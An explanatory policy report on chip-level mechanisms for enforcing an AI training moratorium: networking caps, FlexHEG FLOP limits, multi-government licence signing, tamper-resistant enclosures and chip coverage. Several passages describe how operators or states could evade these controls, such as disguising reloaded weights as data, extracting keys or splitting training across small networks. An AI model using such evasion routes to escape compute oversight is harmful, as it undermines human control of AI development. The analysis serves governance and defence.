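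Suppose several groups of chips each train a copy of a model with a trillion weights and regularly share their updates. At two bytes per weight, each exchange is 2 terabytes. An H100 can exchange data with neighbouring chips at about 900 gigabytes a second, so an exchange at that speed takes about two seconds. With a cap of 1 gigabyte a second for the whole group, it takes 33 minutes. A training run with 100,000 exchanges would then need more than six years for the exchanges alone.

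The same cap would hardly affect inference. A group of 256 chips, each producing a thousand words a second, would send out about 1.5 megabytes a second, less than 0.2% of the limit. Video would need more bandwidth, and loading a new trillion-weight model would take half an hour.

Developers can weaken a cap's effect by training in ways that need less communication. Methods for training across distant sites exchange updates less often, and cutting the number of exchanges a hundredfold would reduce six years of communication to 23 days.

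A fixed set relies on encryption instead. Petrie and Aarne describe a way for guarantee processors to form a cluster, which could also enforce such a set:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission and for the other chips' public keys. It could also find the keys in a table stored on the device, without asking anyone.
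3. Each processor creates a new key for the data it sends, and encrypts that key so that only the approved chips can read it.
4. Other chips can receive the data but cannot decrypt it.

Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power, by one rough estimate. An attacker who compromised one chip could use the keys it held to read or fake messages from the chips that had sent data to it, but would not gain access to the whole cluster.

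If the authority stopped answering, new clusters could not form, but chips could still work alone, so lawful users would lose less than with an off-switch. However, they would need approval for each replacement chip. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year found at one American supercomputing centre, a set of 1,000 chips would need four or five replacements a year. Scientists who run very large simulations would also need permission for bigger sets.

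The right set size depends on the moratorium's compute limit. A set of 1,000 chips would take almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, too long to finish a run of that size during a short moratorium, but it could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 290 days. Reducing the set to 256 chips would raise that to about three years, but would interfere with more of the work that is lawful.

Some AI development could continue on small groups of chips, including the stage of reinforcement learning in which a model generates answers. A developer can also train several smaller networks separately and send each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip would have no simple way to detect that it was training only one part of such a system. They expect systems built from smaller parts to be less capable, so a regulator could compensate by setting a lower limit.

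### FlexHEG rule sets

A FlexHEG could apply the moratorium's rule directly. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, sets two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

A limit on FLOP would work roughly as follows:

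1. The parties in charge sign the rule, and the owner installs it as a firmware update.
2. The guarantee processor keeps a log of the computation behind each result, as described in the previous section.
3. Before the chip continues or combines earlier results, the processor works out the new total.
4. If the total would exceed the limit, the processor blocks the operation.
5. The rule expires after a set period, such as three months. Unless the owner installs a new one, the chip stops or falls back on a simpler set of rules.

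This is the only one of the four designs that measures what the moratorium forbids, and it works without anyone having to notice a violation first. But it is no more reliable than its log, and reloading weights disguised as training data would reset the count to zero.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two remedies. The processor could accept outside data only after an auditor had inspected it, or only after a delay. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months. This would greatly slow a cheater, but honest developers would also have to wait three months to train on new data.

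Rules about purpose are much harder to enforce. Petrie and colleagues explain that a chip searching software for security flaws cannot determine whether its user plans to repair or exploit them. A classifier could flag suspected forbidden work, but if it blocked a lawful run by mistake, the developer might have to reveal secrets to prove that the run was lawful.

The designers leave open who sets the rules. An owner could lock its own chips into a rule for a fixed time and prove this to others. A national regulator could set the rules for chips in its country, or a required number of governments could sign them together.

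| Design | Can it tell a forbidden run from permitted work? | What happens without valid permission | Main costs to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | No | The chip stops | Regular applications, and lost allowance after a restart |
| Embedded off-switch | No | The chip stops | About 0.5% of the chip's area, and a stoppage if licences are late |
| Networking limit | Partly, by the size of the cluster | Chips work alone or in small groups | About 3% of computing power for encryption, and permission for large clusters |
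| FlexHEG rule set | Yes for a FLOP limit, if the log is complete | The chip stops or follows simpler rules | An unmeasured slowdown, regular updates and checks on outside data |

The designs work better together. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips run without a licence as long as they stay in small groups or use models that the authorities have approved as safe. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly argues that regulators should approve the largest training runs in advance, as they do with rocket launches. He notes that only a few companies carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. During a moratorium, the authorities could refuse permission for large clusters while most of the world's chips continued to run inference.

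That arrangement seems the most promising for a moratorium, because refusing permission would not disrupt everyone else. But Petrie and colleagues consider the fallback rules technically very difficult to build. Making owners update the rules would also be hard, so a loophole might stay open as long as the chips lasted.

### Who holds the signing keys

Whoever signs the licences or rules can decide which chips work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that chips should need periodic authorisation from the "compute provider". CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew the licence. Petrie thinks manufacturers should not decide, because a company may not want the bad publicity of cutting off a customer. He would let manufacturers deliver licences that a regulator had approved.

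A single regulator might be acceptable for export controls, but it would not work for a moratorium between rivals. If an American agency held the only keys, it could switch off China's chips, but if each government held the keys to its own chips, either could license a training run that the moratorium forbids.

Supporters therefore propose shared control, in which a chip accepts a licence or update only if enough parties have signed it. The arithmetic for three governments shows the difficulty:

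| Signatures required | Who can permit a forbidden run | Who can block lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any one government | Only all three together |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | Only all three together | Any one government |

If a chip needs *k* signatures out of *n*, it takes *k* parties to permit something and *n* − *k* + 1 to block it. For a given *n*, raising *k* makes cheating harder, because more parties must agree to permit a use, but it also makes coercion easier, because fewer are needed to block one.

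*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to run a chip, so that no single state could disable another's chips. This is a reasonable protection against political abuse, but it would make the moratorium pointless, because any of those states could cheat by signing its own licence.

The same work suggests requiring every approving state to sign any change to a rule set, while letting a majority extend the existing rules when negotiations fail. This would prevent one state from threatening to let everyone else's chips expire. With only three states, though, two could still make that threat against the third.

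If one signature were enough to extend the rules, a state could also cheat by agreeing to stricter rules and then secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. One proposed remedy is to keep each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so that the state could not issue two conflicting ones. The details still need research.

The objections about coercion, outages and concentrated power are serious, and the designers themselves have raised them. A majority could write a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country. A government could refuse licences to a company for political reasons. Rules are somewhat safer than licences in this respect because they usually apply to everyone, while a licence lets the authority single out one owner.

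Losing the keys or the network could be as damaging as abuse of an embedded off-switch. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would never work again, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. If the network failed, owners could send their licence requests by satellite or carry them on storage devices, and he suggests that licences last for days to allow time for this. A shorter licence would stop a forbidden run sooner but leave less time to fix an outage.

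Anyone who stole enough signing keys could produce valid licences for any number of chips. Requiring several independent signatures would reduce this risk, as would using different keys for different batches of chips.

Even without theft, a state that shares control of the chips might secretly discover how to unlock its own, then refuse to sign updates for everyone else's. The other states would be left with the old rules, or with chips that no longer worked, while the cheating state trained freely. *International Security Applications* argues that this danger would make hardware-enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. It concludes that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, because a state that detected cheating could resume its own training at once. However, the hardware would not stop a forbidden training run under such an agreement.

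Letting owners lock their own chips may be a workable compromise. Two governments could each have their developers commit to the FLOP limit for, say, six months. The governments would check each other's commitments and renew them well before they expired. A refusal to renew would give the other side some warning, and neither government would hold a key to the other's chips. But each side would have to trust a lock on hardware its rival holds.

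## Protecting the mechanism from its owner and its maker

Location checks, records and licences all run on hardware that the operator can take to a laboratory. The verifier's fourth task is to stop the operator from falsifying a chip's reports or removing its limits, and to make sure the maker did not include a way to bypass them.

Most commercial chip security deals with an easier problem, which is keeping cloud customers' data from the cloud company's staff and from hackers who break into its systems. For this, chip makers offer confidential computing, which keeps a customer's program and data in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that other software on the same machine cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's current version, in which the server's main processor and the GPU both supply attestations.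 The GPU releases the session keys only after both pass.

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of AI and cryptography, trusted execution environments defend against software attacks, and recent designs have given up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. Cloud customers can accept this because the cloud company guards the building. Under a moratorium, the guards would work for the party the verifier suspects. A government could also ruin as many chips as it liked while learning how to defeat the protections on the rest.

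### Smugglers, companies and states

A smuggler mainly wants chips to work in a country where they should not be, so the mechanism has to withstand altered software, false paperwork and decoys, but usually not laboratory attacks. Some buyers are more capable, and Ansari expects well-funded groups in permissive countries to tamper physically with selected chips.

A company has engineers and its own data centres, but its employees might reveal tampering. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to involve only a few trusted people and to alter few enough chips that it could report them as lost. As an example of a larger fraud, they cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, in which dozens of employees helped make the technical changes.

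A state could secretly assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the mechanism, using laboratories that can image and edit a chip's circuits. It might also influence the chip's design. If it decided to break the agreement openly, it could assign thousands of them.

| Adversary | What a location check must withstand | What usage records must withstand | What a licence or off-switch must withstand |
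|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | Decoys and altered software | Little, because the buyer declares nothing | Copied or reused licences |
| Company | Tampering with a few chips | False readings and disguised work | Firmware flaws and hoarded licences |
| State acting secretly | Keys extracted in a laboratory | Hidden flaws in chips it helped to design | Secret changes to thousands of chips |
| State acting openly | Nothing, because its refusal to answer is the warning | Nothing, for the same reason | An open effort to unlock every chip it owns |

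The last row shows why enforcement needs stronger hardware than verification. A tamper-evident device reveals that someone has interfered with it, while a tamper-resistant device is hard to interfere with. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, as long as nobody can alter a large number of chips unnoticed. If the chip must also limit how its owner can use it in the future, the enclosure must disable the chip before the owner can remove that limit.

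Ansari also recommends tamper evidence, comparing it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. A state could still attack its own chips, but inspectors should be able to find traces. This standard is realistic for a moratorium if inspectors can reach the chips and other governments are ready to act on what they find.

### Defences against the owner

In the running example, an operator has to defeat the mechanism on 29,000 chips to carry out the forbidden run. If each chip took one laboratory machine a full day, the job would keep about 80 machines busy for a year, and the operator would also lose any chips damaged in the process. At ten minutes per chip, a single machine could finish in about seven months. The time and money needed per chip therefore matter more than whether a state can defeat the mechanism at all, but Petrie and Aarne say they are difficult to estimate.

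Someone with scanning equipment might be able to read a private key that a chip stores permanently. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key. It measures small differences left by manufacturing, like those Tee and Happel used to tell GPUs apart, and computes the key from them when the chip needs it. The key still exists briefly in the chip's circuits during use, so a PUF reduces the risk without removing it.

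The same principle can protect an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest embedding a conductive mesh in the wall and deriving the key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting through the wall would change those properties, so the key could no longer be derived. Computing the key may take seconds, though, which is too slow to respond to some attacks.

A sensing enclosure responds faster. Its sensors continuously measure the mesh and detect unusual temperatures, voltages or radiation, and a battery powers them when the main supply is off. After an intrusion, the device can erase its keys or destroy the chip, for example with a voltage surge.

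Erasing the keys prevents false attestations, because the chip can no longer sign anything. But the owner may still be able to use the chip for secret training. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any chip that stops sending it. Destroying the chip would prevent its use, but false alarms would be expensive. If the mechanism wrongly destroyed 0.1% of a million chips each year, the owners would lose 1,000 chips a year, worth $30 million at $30,000 each.

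Small security devices of this kind already exist. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that four devices from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under the main US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model.

AI chips are harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure or carry the heat away from its surface. Chips also fail, and technicians cannot simply open a sealed enclosure to make repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A manufacturer could put spare chips inside a larger enclosure, but an attacker who opened it would reach many chips at once.

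Petrie's embedded off-switches rely on thousands of separate security blocks. Petrie points out that the features of advanced chips are smaller than most circuit-editing tools can resolve. Designers could also place each block's security circuits beside the essential circuits they control, so that an attempt to remove the security circuits might ruin the essential ones.

Ansari doubts that Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block is enough for the protections found in bank cards and payment terminals. Petrie's main design does not need the ones that hide secret keys, because a block can check a licence with a public key alone. Part of the objection still holds, because the blocks would need protection against deliberately induced errors.

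Location checks and signed records can't avoid secrets in the same way, because the chip needs a private key to sign them. An off-switch may therefore be easier to protect from key extraction than the attestations a regulator would use to decide when to trigger it.

Seals and cameras are much simpler, and most data centres already have cameras. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but think it would be hard to break the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. Random inspection makes even imperfect seals useful. If 29,000 of a million chips have been altered, inspectors who always recognise tampering need to inspect about 100 chips to detect it, the same number as for missing chips. If they recognise only one altered chip in ten, they need to inspect about 1,030, which Shavit's estimate puts at roughly a year's work for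 one inspector.

Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. The main use of an enclosure against a state is therefore to make tampering slow and visible enough for inspectors to catch.

### Unique keys and shared keys

The damage from a stolen key depends on how many chips use it. If every chip has its own key, an owner who extracts one can fake replies from that chip alone. That gives the owner one unmonitored chip out of the 29,000 needed for the forbidden run.

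This protection works only if the verifier keeps a register linking each key to one chip and rejects any key that appears in two places. If the verifier checked only that a device was genuine, and not which device it was, an owner could use one stolen key to sign replies for any number of fake chips.

If all the chips shared a secret, a laboratory could gain by extracting it even if that meant destroying hundreds of them. Shared secrets are easy to overlook. Petrie and Aarne consider a design in which breaking the enclosure destroys the key that a chip needs to decrypt its firmware. An attacker who obtained one decrypted copy of the firmware might be able to run it on every chip of that model, even without the key. One dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak such a copy.

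The keys that makers use to sign firmware and regulators use to sign licences are also shared secrets in effect, even though they never enter the chip. Anyone who stole one could target every chip that accepts its signatures.

Unique keys also offer little protection if each one is easy to extract. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that an attacker could extract the root attestation secret from one generation of AMD server processors using software alone. An attacker who does not have to open each machine can repeat the work across a whole data centre.

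### Six reasons to doubt the chips

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to relying on the security features built into AI chips. The first is the features' mixed track record. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had failures in secure boot, the process that checks firmware when a device starts. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. There has been progress too. Hackers used to get around iPhone restrictions regularly, but publicly known methods no longer work on phones with up-to-date software.

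The evidence since then has mostly been bad for confidential computing. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), two attacks disclosed by researchers in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, let someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from its TEEs. Fixing the underlying weakness requires changing the processor's hardware. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail, and that an attacker could use the stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing as well. *πCreds* (2026) notes that vendors don't promise to resist physical attacks, but that extracting an attestation key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

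These results are a serious warning for any verifier who wants to use today's TEEs to check an operator's workload. They bear less directly on location checks, because the stolen keys belonged to Intel and AMD processors, and a GPU could sign its location replies with its own key.

Baker and colleagues also worry about how companies develop chips. The security researchers they interviewed said hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. When the paper appeared in 2025, Nvidia had no programme for paying people who report flaws, and its AI chips lacked a separate module used only for security. Other companies' rewards rarely exceed $100,000, far less than a forbidden training run might be worth to a government.

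Chipmakers also often have an incentive to put performance ahead of security, because extra checks can slow a chip down or delay its release, and customers mostly pay for speed. A moratorium could change this incentive if governments refused to count or license chips that failed a security test.

The verifier also can't trust the operating environment, because the owner controls the building and the network. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, but this helps a verifier only if the verifier also oversees the guards or cameras. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras, which inspectors could check on site.

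A manufacturer can often fix firmware with an update, but it can't fix a flaw in the circuits that way. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. A government that discovered such a flaw during a moratorium would probably keep using the chips and rely on inspectors instead.

The remaining obstacle is that a verifier may distrust the companies that designed and manufactured the chip as much as it distrusts the operator who owns the chip.

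Baker and colleagues suggest moving more of the verification work to separate devices, such as power sensors and network monitors, that both sides have examined. The verifier could buy these devices from suppliers it trusts, and would not have to persuade Nvidia to redesign a GPU. The operator would then worry that the devices would be used to spy on it, so trust would still be a problem, but with simpler hardware.

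### China's suspicions about the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia sells to Chinese customers. A backdoor gives an outsider hidden access to a device. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025).

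*China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, mentions that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act less than three months before the summons.

Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or gave anyone remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. But within two weeks, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work.

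The summons is weak evidence that the H20 has a backdoor, since China also has an interest in steering buyers towards its own chip makers. But it is good evidence of how Beijing might respond to an American verification mechanism, because Beijing objected to tracking and remote shutdown, which a moratorium might require.

American officials would have similar worries about Chinese chips, and would probably need to inspect chips made by Huawei to verify China's compliance. The chipmaker, the data centre's operator and the Chinese government might cooperate to deceive them. Baker and colleagues point out that this is an unusual problem for security engineers, who can normally assume that at least one of the companies involved is honest.

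A chip could contain hidden functions that threaten its operator, the verifier, or both. An operator would worry that the maker could spy on its work or disable its chips. Petrie and Aarne add the risk of subtler sabotage, in which a chip introduces unpredictable errors that slow down a rival's research. A verifier would worry that the maker had left its own government a secret way to evade the checks.

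### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in way to disable a chip creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia distinguishes kill switches from optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

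Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to decrypt messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that the built-in access also damaged users' confidence in the technology.

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group associated with the Center for AI Safety, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that ping-based location checks are not a backdoor, because the software would have an openly stated purpose and the chip's owner would control it. The checks would not let anyone disable a chip or read its work. The Clipper Chip, by contrast, was a secret government design meant to give officials access to private messages.

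The reply is convincing about pings. Nvidia itself now offers a location tool. When the company described the tool in December 2025, it said its servers could only receive data from the chips, not control them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia repeated that its GPUs had no kill switch.

But the group overstates the legal protection when it says the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars interpreting the Act as requiring them.

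The reply is also weaker for a moratorium than for export controls. An owner who controls the location software has little reason to fear spying but more opportunity to cheat. A moratorium might also need licences or off-switches, which would let someone else stop the chip. Nvidia's objection applies to these even if the design is public, because anyone who stole enough of the signing keys could misuse them. Spreading security blocks across the chip protects against an owner who wants to remove the limit, but not against someone who has stolen the keys and can sign licences.

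Nvidia has a commercial interest in its argument, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington could disable. The argument may still be right, but China or an international inspector could not rely on a denial from the manufacturer, however sincere.

### Open designs and joint inspection

For both countries to trust a mechanism, each would have to be able to check it. Petrie and colleagues propose making the FlexHEG design open source and having every party monitor production of the guarantee processors and their enclosures. Open-source roots of trust, such as OpenTitan, already exist. Each government could hire its own experts to look for flaws.

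An open design would also be easier for attackers to study, which is why manufacturers of secure enclosures often keep the details secret. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some parts for review and keeping others confidential, so that a cheat has to worry about unknown checks. That would work better for a verifier's own tests than for a device inside a rival's data centre, where the rival would want to know what every part did.

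Publishing a design does not show that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues outline how inspectors could check:

1. The maker discloses the relevant part of the design, including its circuit layout.
2. Experts from both sides examine the design for flaws and hidden functions.
3. Inspectors choose finished chips at random, after production, so that the maker cannot prepare special ones for them.
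4. They remove each chip's layers one at a time and photograph the circuits with an electron microscope.
5. Software compares the images with the disclosed layout and checks that the layout matches the intended logic.

The process destroys the chips, but the sample can again be about 100, or about $3 million worth of H100s. If the maker has put the same backdoor in every chip, any sample will contain it.

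Recognising the backdoor is the hard part, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors and modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning different layers on separate copies of a chip at the same time, or examining only the security module. Examining only the module is faster, but inspectors would also have to confirm that it controls the functions it is supposed to, because a maker could install a perfect open-source root of trust as a decoy. Baker and colleagues still list comparing scanned circuits with a claimed design as a problem that needs research.

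The maker could also lie about a chip's speed. If a million declared chips were 2.9% faster than their specifications, the operator could complete the forbidden run with the extra capacity while the records seemed to account for everything the chips could do. To check the speed, inspectors could compare new chips with familiar ones or work out the number of operations per clock cycle from the circuits.

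Even if the circuits contain nothing malicious, the maker might keep copies of the private keys it installs, or sign a firmware update that helps its own government. Deriving each key inside the chip from manufacturing variation could reduce the risk of copied keys, provided the circuits never send the key out. To reduce the risk from updates, Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the maker's authority to sign them by itself. The parties would then have to agree on every security fix, which might delay an urgent one.

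These measures would be easiest to apply to a small, simple device that the two countries designed together. They would be much harder to apply to a whole GPU, whose maker has valuable secrets and often releases new versions. If a joint design is not ready in time, governments can use the physical inspections that Scher and Thiergart recommend as a substitute for secure chips.

### Replacing a broken signature algorithm

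Even a perfectly built chip depends on the security of its digital signature algorithm. If someone finds a way to forge signatures, an operator can produce false attestations without opening a chip. Giving each chip a unique key does not prevent this if all the chips use the same broken algorithm.

Quantum computers are the best-known threat. Petrie warns that they may be able to break commonly used public-key algorithms, and notes that experts were still reviewing quantum-resistant replacements in 2025.

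The main version of his off-switch uses ECDSA, one of the vulnerable algorithms, with the regulator's public key built permanently into the circuits. This stops anyone from substituting a false key, but the algorithm can't be replaced either. Ansari cites the same problem in existing TEEs, where a broken algorithm in the hardware may mean replacing the hardware.

Putting the signature algorithm in firmware makes it easier to change, but only if the maker acts before an attacker can forge signatures. A chip normally uses its existing algorithm to check that an update is genuine, so an attacker who can forge signatures can also install false updates. Chips for a moratorium should therefore support at least two unrelated algorithms from the start and accept an update only if both signatures are valid. If either signature were enough, the system would be only as strong as the weaker algorithm.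 The verifier should apply the same rule to attestations.

Petrie similarly suggests that different off-switch blocks in the same chip use different algorithms, including some that resist quantum computers. An attacker who broke one algorithm would still face the blocks that used the others.

He also sketches a block that uses no cryptographic algorithm. The block and the regulator share 10,000 secret bits (ones and zeros), and each monthly licence has to contain 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. About 100 licences over five years, including some for restarts, would reveal at most half of the bits. An attacker who kept every licence would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits, with roughly 2²⁵, or 34 million, possible combinations. If the block allowed one attempt per second, trying them all would take about a year. This design brings back the danger of storing secrets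 in the chip, so each block would need its own set of bits.

All of these precautions have to be in the chip before it leaves the factory. If a chip has only one algorithm, fixed in its circuits, and someone breaks that algorithm, the verifier will have to rely on seals, cameras and inspectors until the owner replaces the chip.

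## Covering enough of the world's chips, and how long that would take

A chip without any of these mechanisms sends no signed replies, keeps no trustworthy records and needs no licence. The verifier's fifth task is to prevent anyone from secretly gathering enough of these chips (29,000 in the running example) for a forbidden run. How soon the verifier could do this depends on when the mechanisms are ready and how many chips the industry sells before then.

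### How ready each mechanism is

Ansari sorts mechanisms into four grades of readiness. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a working prototype or product exists, and "near-term" if engineers could build it without basic research. It "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and is "speculative" if nobody has shown a clear way to build it. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, describe readiness in words instead of using a scale.

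| Mechanism | What it needs | Ansari | Baker and colleagues | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Exists now | Currently deployable | A supplement that struggles to find hidden sites | Under 1 year |
| Chip registry | Existing record-keeping methods | Near-term | Possible, but existing chips are a challenge | Under 1 year |
| Power sensors and workload classifiers | Devices outside the chip | Currently deployable if operators cooperate | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain | Under 2 years |
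| Signed location pings | Firmware | Near-term | Not rated | 6 months to 4 years |
| Operating licences | Firmware, or new silicon for a secure version | Near-term on commercial hardware; R&D to resist states | Major technical challenges | 6 months for firmware |
| Networking limits | External equipment, or new silicon | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it | Not rated | No estimate |
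| Trustworthy FLOP counters | New silicon | Requires R&D | Current chips' security is probably not robust | 18 months to 4 years |
| Embedded off-switches | New silicon | Requires R&D | Not rated | No estimate |
| Training transcripts | Research | Requires R&D | Tests for forged data and code still missing | No estimate |
| FlexHEG | Research and new hardware | Requires R&D | Some versions could be added to existing chips | 1–3 years as an add-on, 2–5 years built in |
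| Licences signed by several governments | Research | Speculative | Not rated | No estimate |

Most of the time estimates come from Scher and Thiergart. The six-month estimate for pings comes from IAPS, the six-month estimate for licences from Petrie, and the estimate for FLOP counters from CNAS.

The raters disagree most about location checks. Ansari is fairly optimistic about them, as are Scher and Thiergart, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives hardware-enabled location tracking a low readiness rating, while rating shipment tracking and data-centre inspections high. Part of the difference is that Scher and Thiergart judged whether engineers could build such a system, while the 2025 ratings were for whether the technology was ready. The low rating also dates from July 2025, five months before Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence. It may also refer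 to a more tamper-resistant version of location tracking, which Ansari does not consider ready either.

The two sources disagree about inspections because they consider different uses for them. Ansari is thinking mainly of visits to known data centres, which inspectors could start now, whereas Baker and colleagues rate inspections poorly as a way to find hidden data centres.

Ansari's ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and he chose the more cautious rating where his sources disagreed. Some of the ratings are already out of date. He wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against evasion, but Rahman and Tajdari, and separately Kimpson, have begun to do so.

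### Time and money

CNAS expected chips with a new mechanism to take four years after development to become widespread. Ansari adds this to the development time and gets six to eight years or more for the mechanisms a treaty most needs. If chipmakers started in earnest now, those mechanisms would be widespread by about 2032 to 2034 at the earliest. He also estimates that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for a few governments to impose a mechanism on it until around 2032 in his pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in his optimistic one, so even a short delay could matter.

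Scher and Thiergart describe a faster route, in which technicians add a FlexHEG to existing chips or servers. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and manufacturing and installation another year. The guarantee processor can be slow and simple, and this route doesn't require a new generation of AI chips. But technicians need physical access to every chip, so someone has to locate the chips first.

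Funders have spent very little on developing these mechanisms. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, enough to buy about 137 H100s at $30,000 each. They expected another $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025, and found that most of the research problems on their list were getting little or no work early that year. The development times are therefore best read as estimates of how long a serious effort would take, rather than forecasts of when the mechanisms will arrive.

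### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, measures the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by an Nvidia H100's, then multiplies the result by the number sold. The chip in the running example is roughly as fast as an H100, so the forbidden run needs about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

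By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and about 16 million of them were in operation, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the forbidden run would need less than 0.06% of it.

Inspectors would be looking for even fewer physical chips, because new ones are faster than an H100. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Fewer than 12,000 of these TPUs could do the work of 29,000 H100s.

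About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips made there. These shares are based on customs records, which may put a smuggled chip in the wrong country. Even so, they show that the Chip Security Act would miss most of the stock, because it covers only exports.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A verifier could therefore cover most of that power by dealing with five American companies. The other 29% was about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for 200 forbidden training runs at once.

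### Why new chips do not solve the problem of old ones

Suppose the stock is 50 million H100-equivalents and doubles every year, which is slightly slower than its recent growth. Suppose also that every chip sold from now on carries the mechanism and that no old chips wear out:

| Years from now | Total stock | Chips without the mechanism | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 million | 50 million | 100% |
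| 1 | 100 million | 50 million | 50% |
| 2 | 200 million | 50 million | 25% |
| 3 | 400 million | 50 million | 12.5% |

After three years, only one-eighth of the world's computing power lacks the mechanism, but that eighth still consists of 50 million old chips. Someone cheating on a moratorium needs a certain number of chips, however small a share of the world's total they are.

Probably only a small share would fail in that time. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate from the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, about 700,000 would be gone after three years. Most existing chips were also sold in the last two years, and chips last for several years. Owners may replace some early to save electricity, but a cheat could buy the discarded ones cheaply.

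Delay leaves more chips uncovered. If chipmakers need 18 months to develop the mechanism, the stock will have grown to about 140 million before they sell the first chip with it, and if they need four years, to 800 million. Growth may well slow before then. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since. Even so, simple firmware ready soon could leave far fewer chips uncovered than an excellent design that arrives in 2030.

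The table also helps explain why estimates of deployment time differ so much. Scher and Thiergart say it would take over a year for new chips to make up a large fraction of the stock, while CNAS allows four years for them to become sufficiently widespread. If the stock doubled every year, new chips would make up half of it after one year and 94% after four. The number of old chips would not fall below 29,000 in either period.

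Better training methods also lower that threshold. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could match the forbidden run's result with about 1,100 chips instead of 29,000. A moratorium meant to prevent a particular capability would have to keep lowering its FLOP limit, and the verifier would have to account for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

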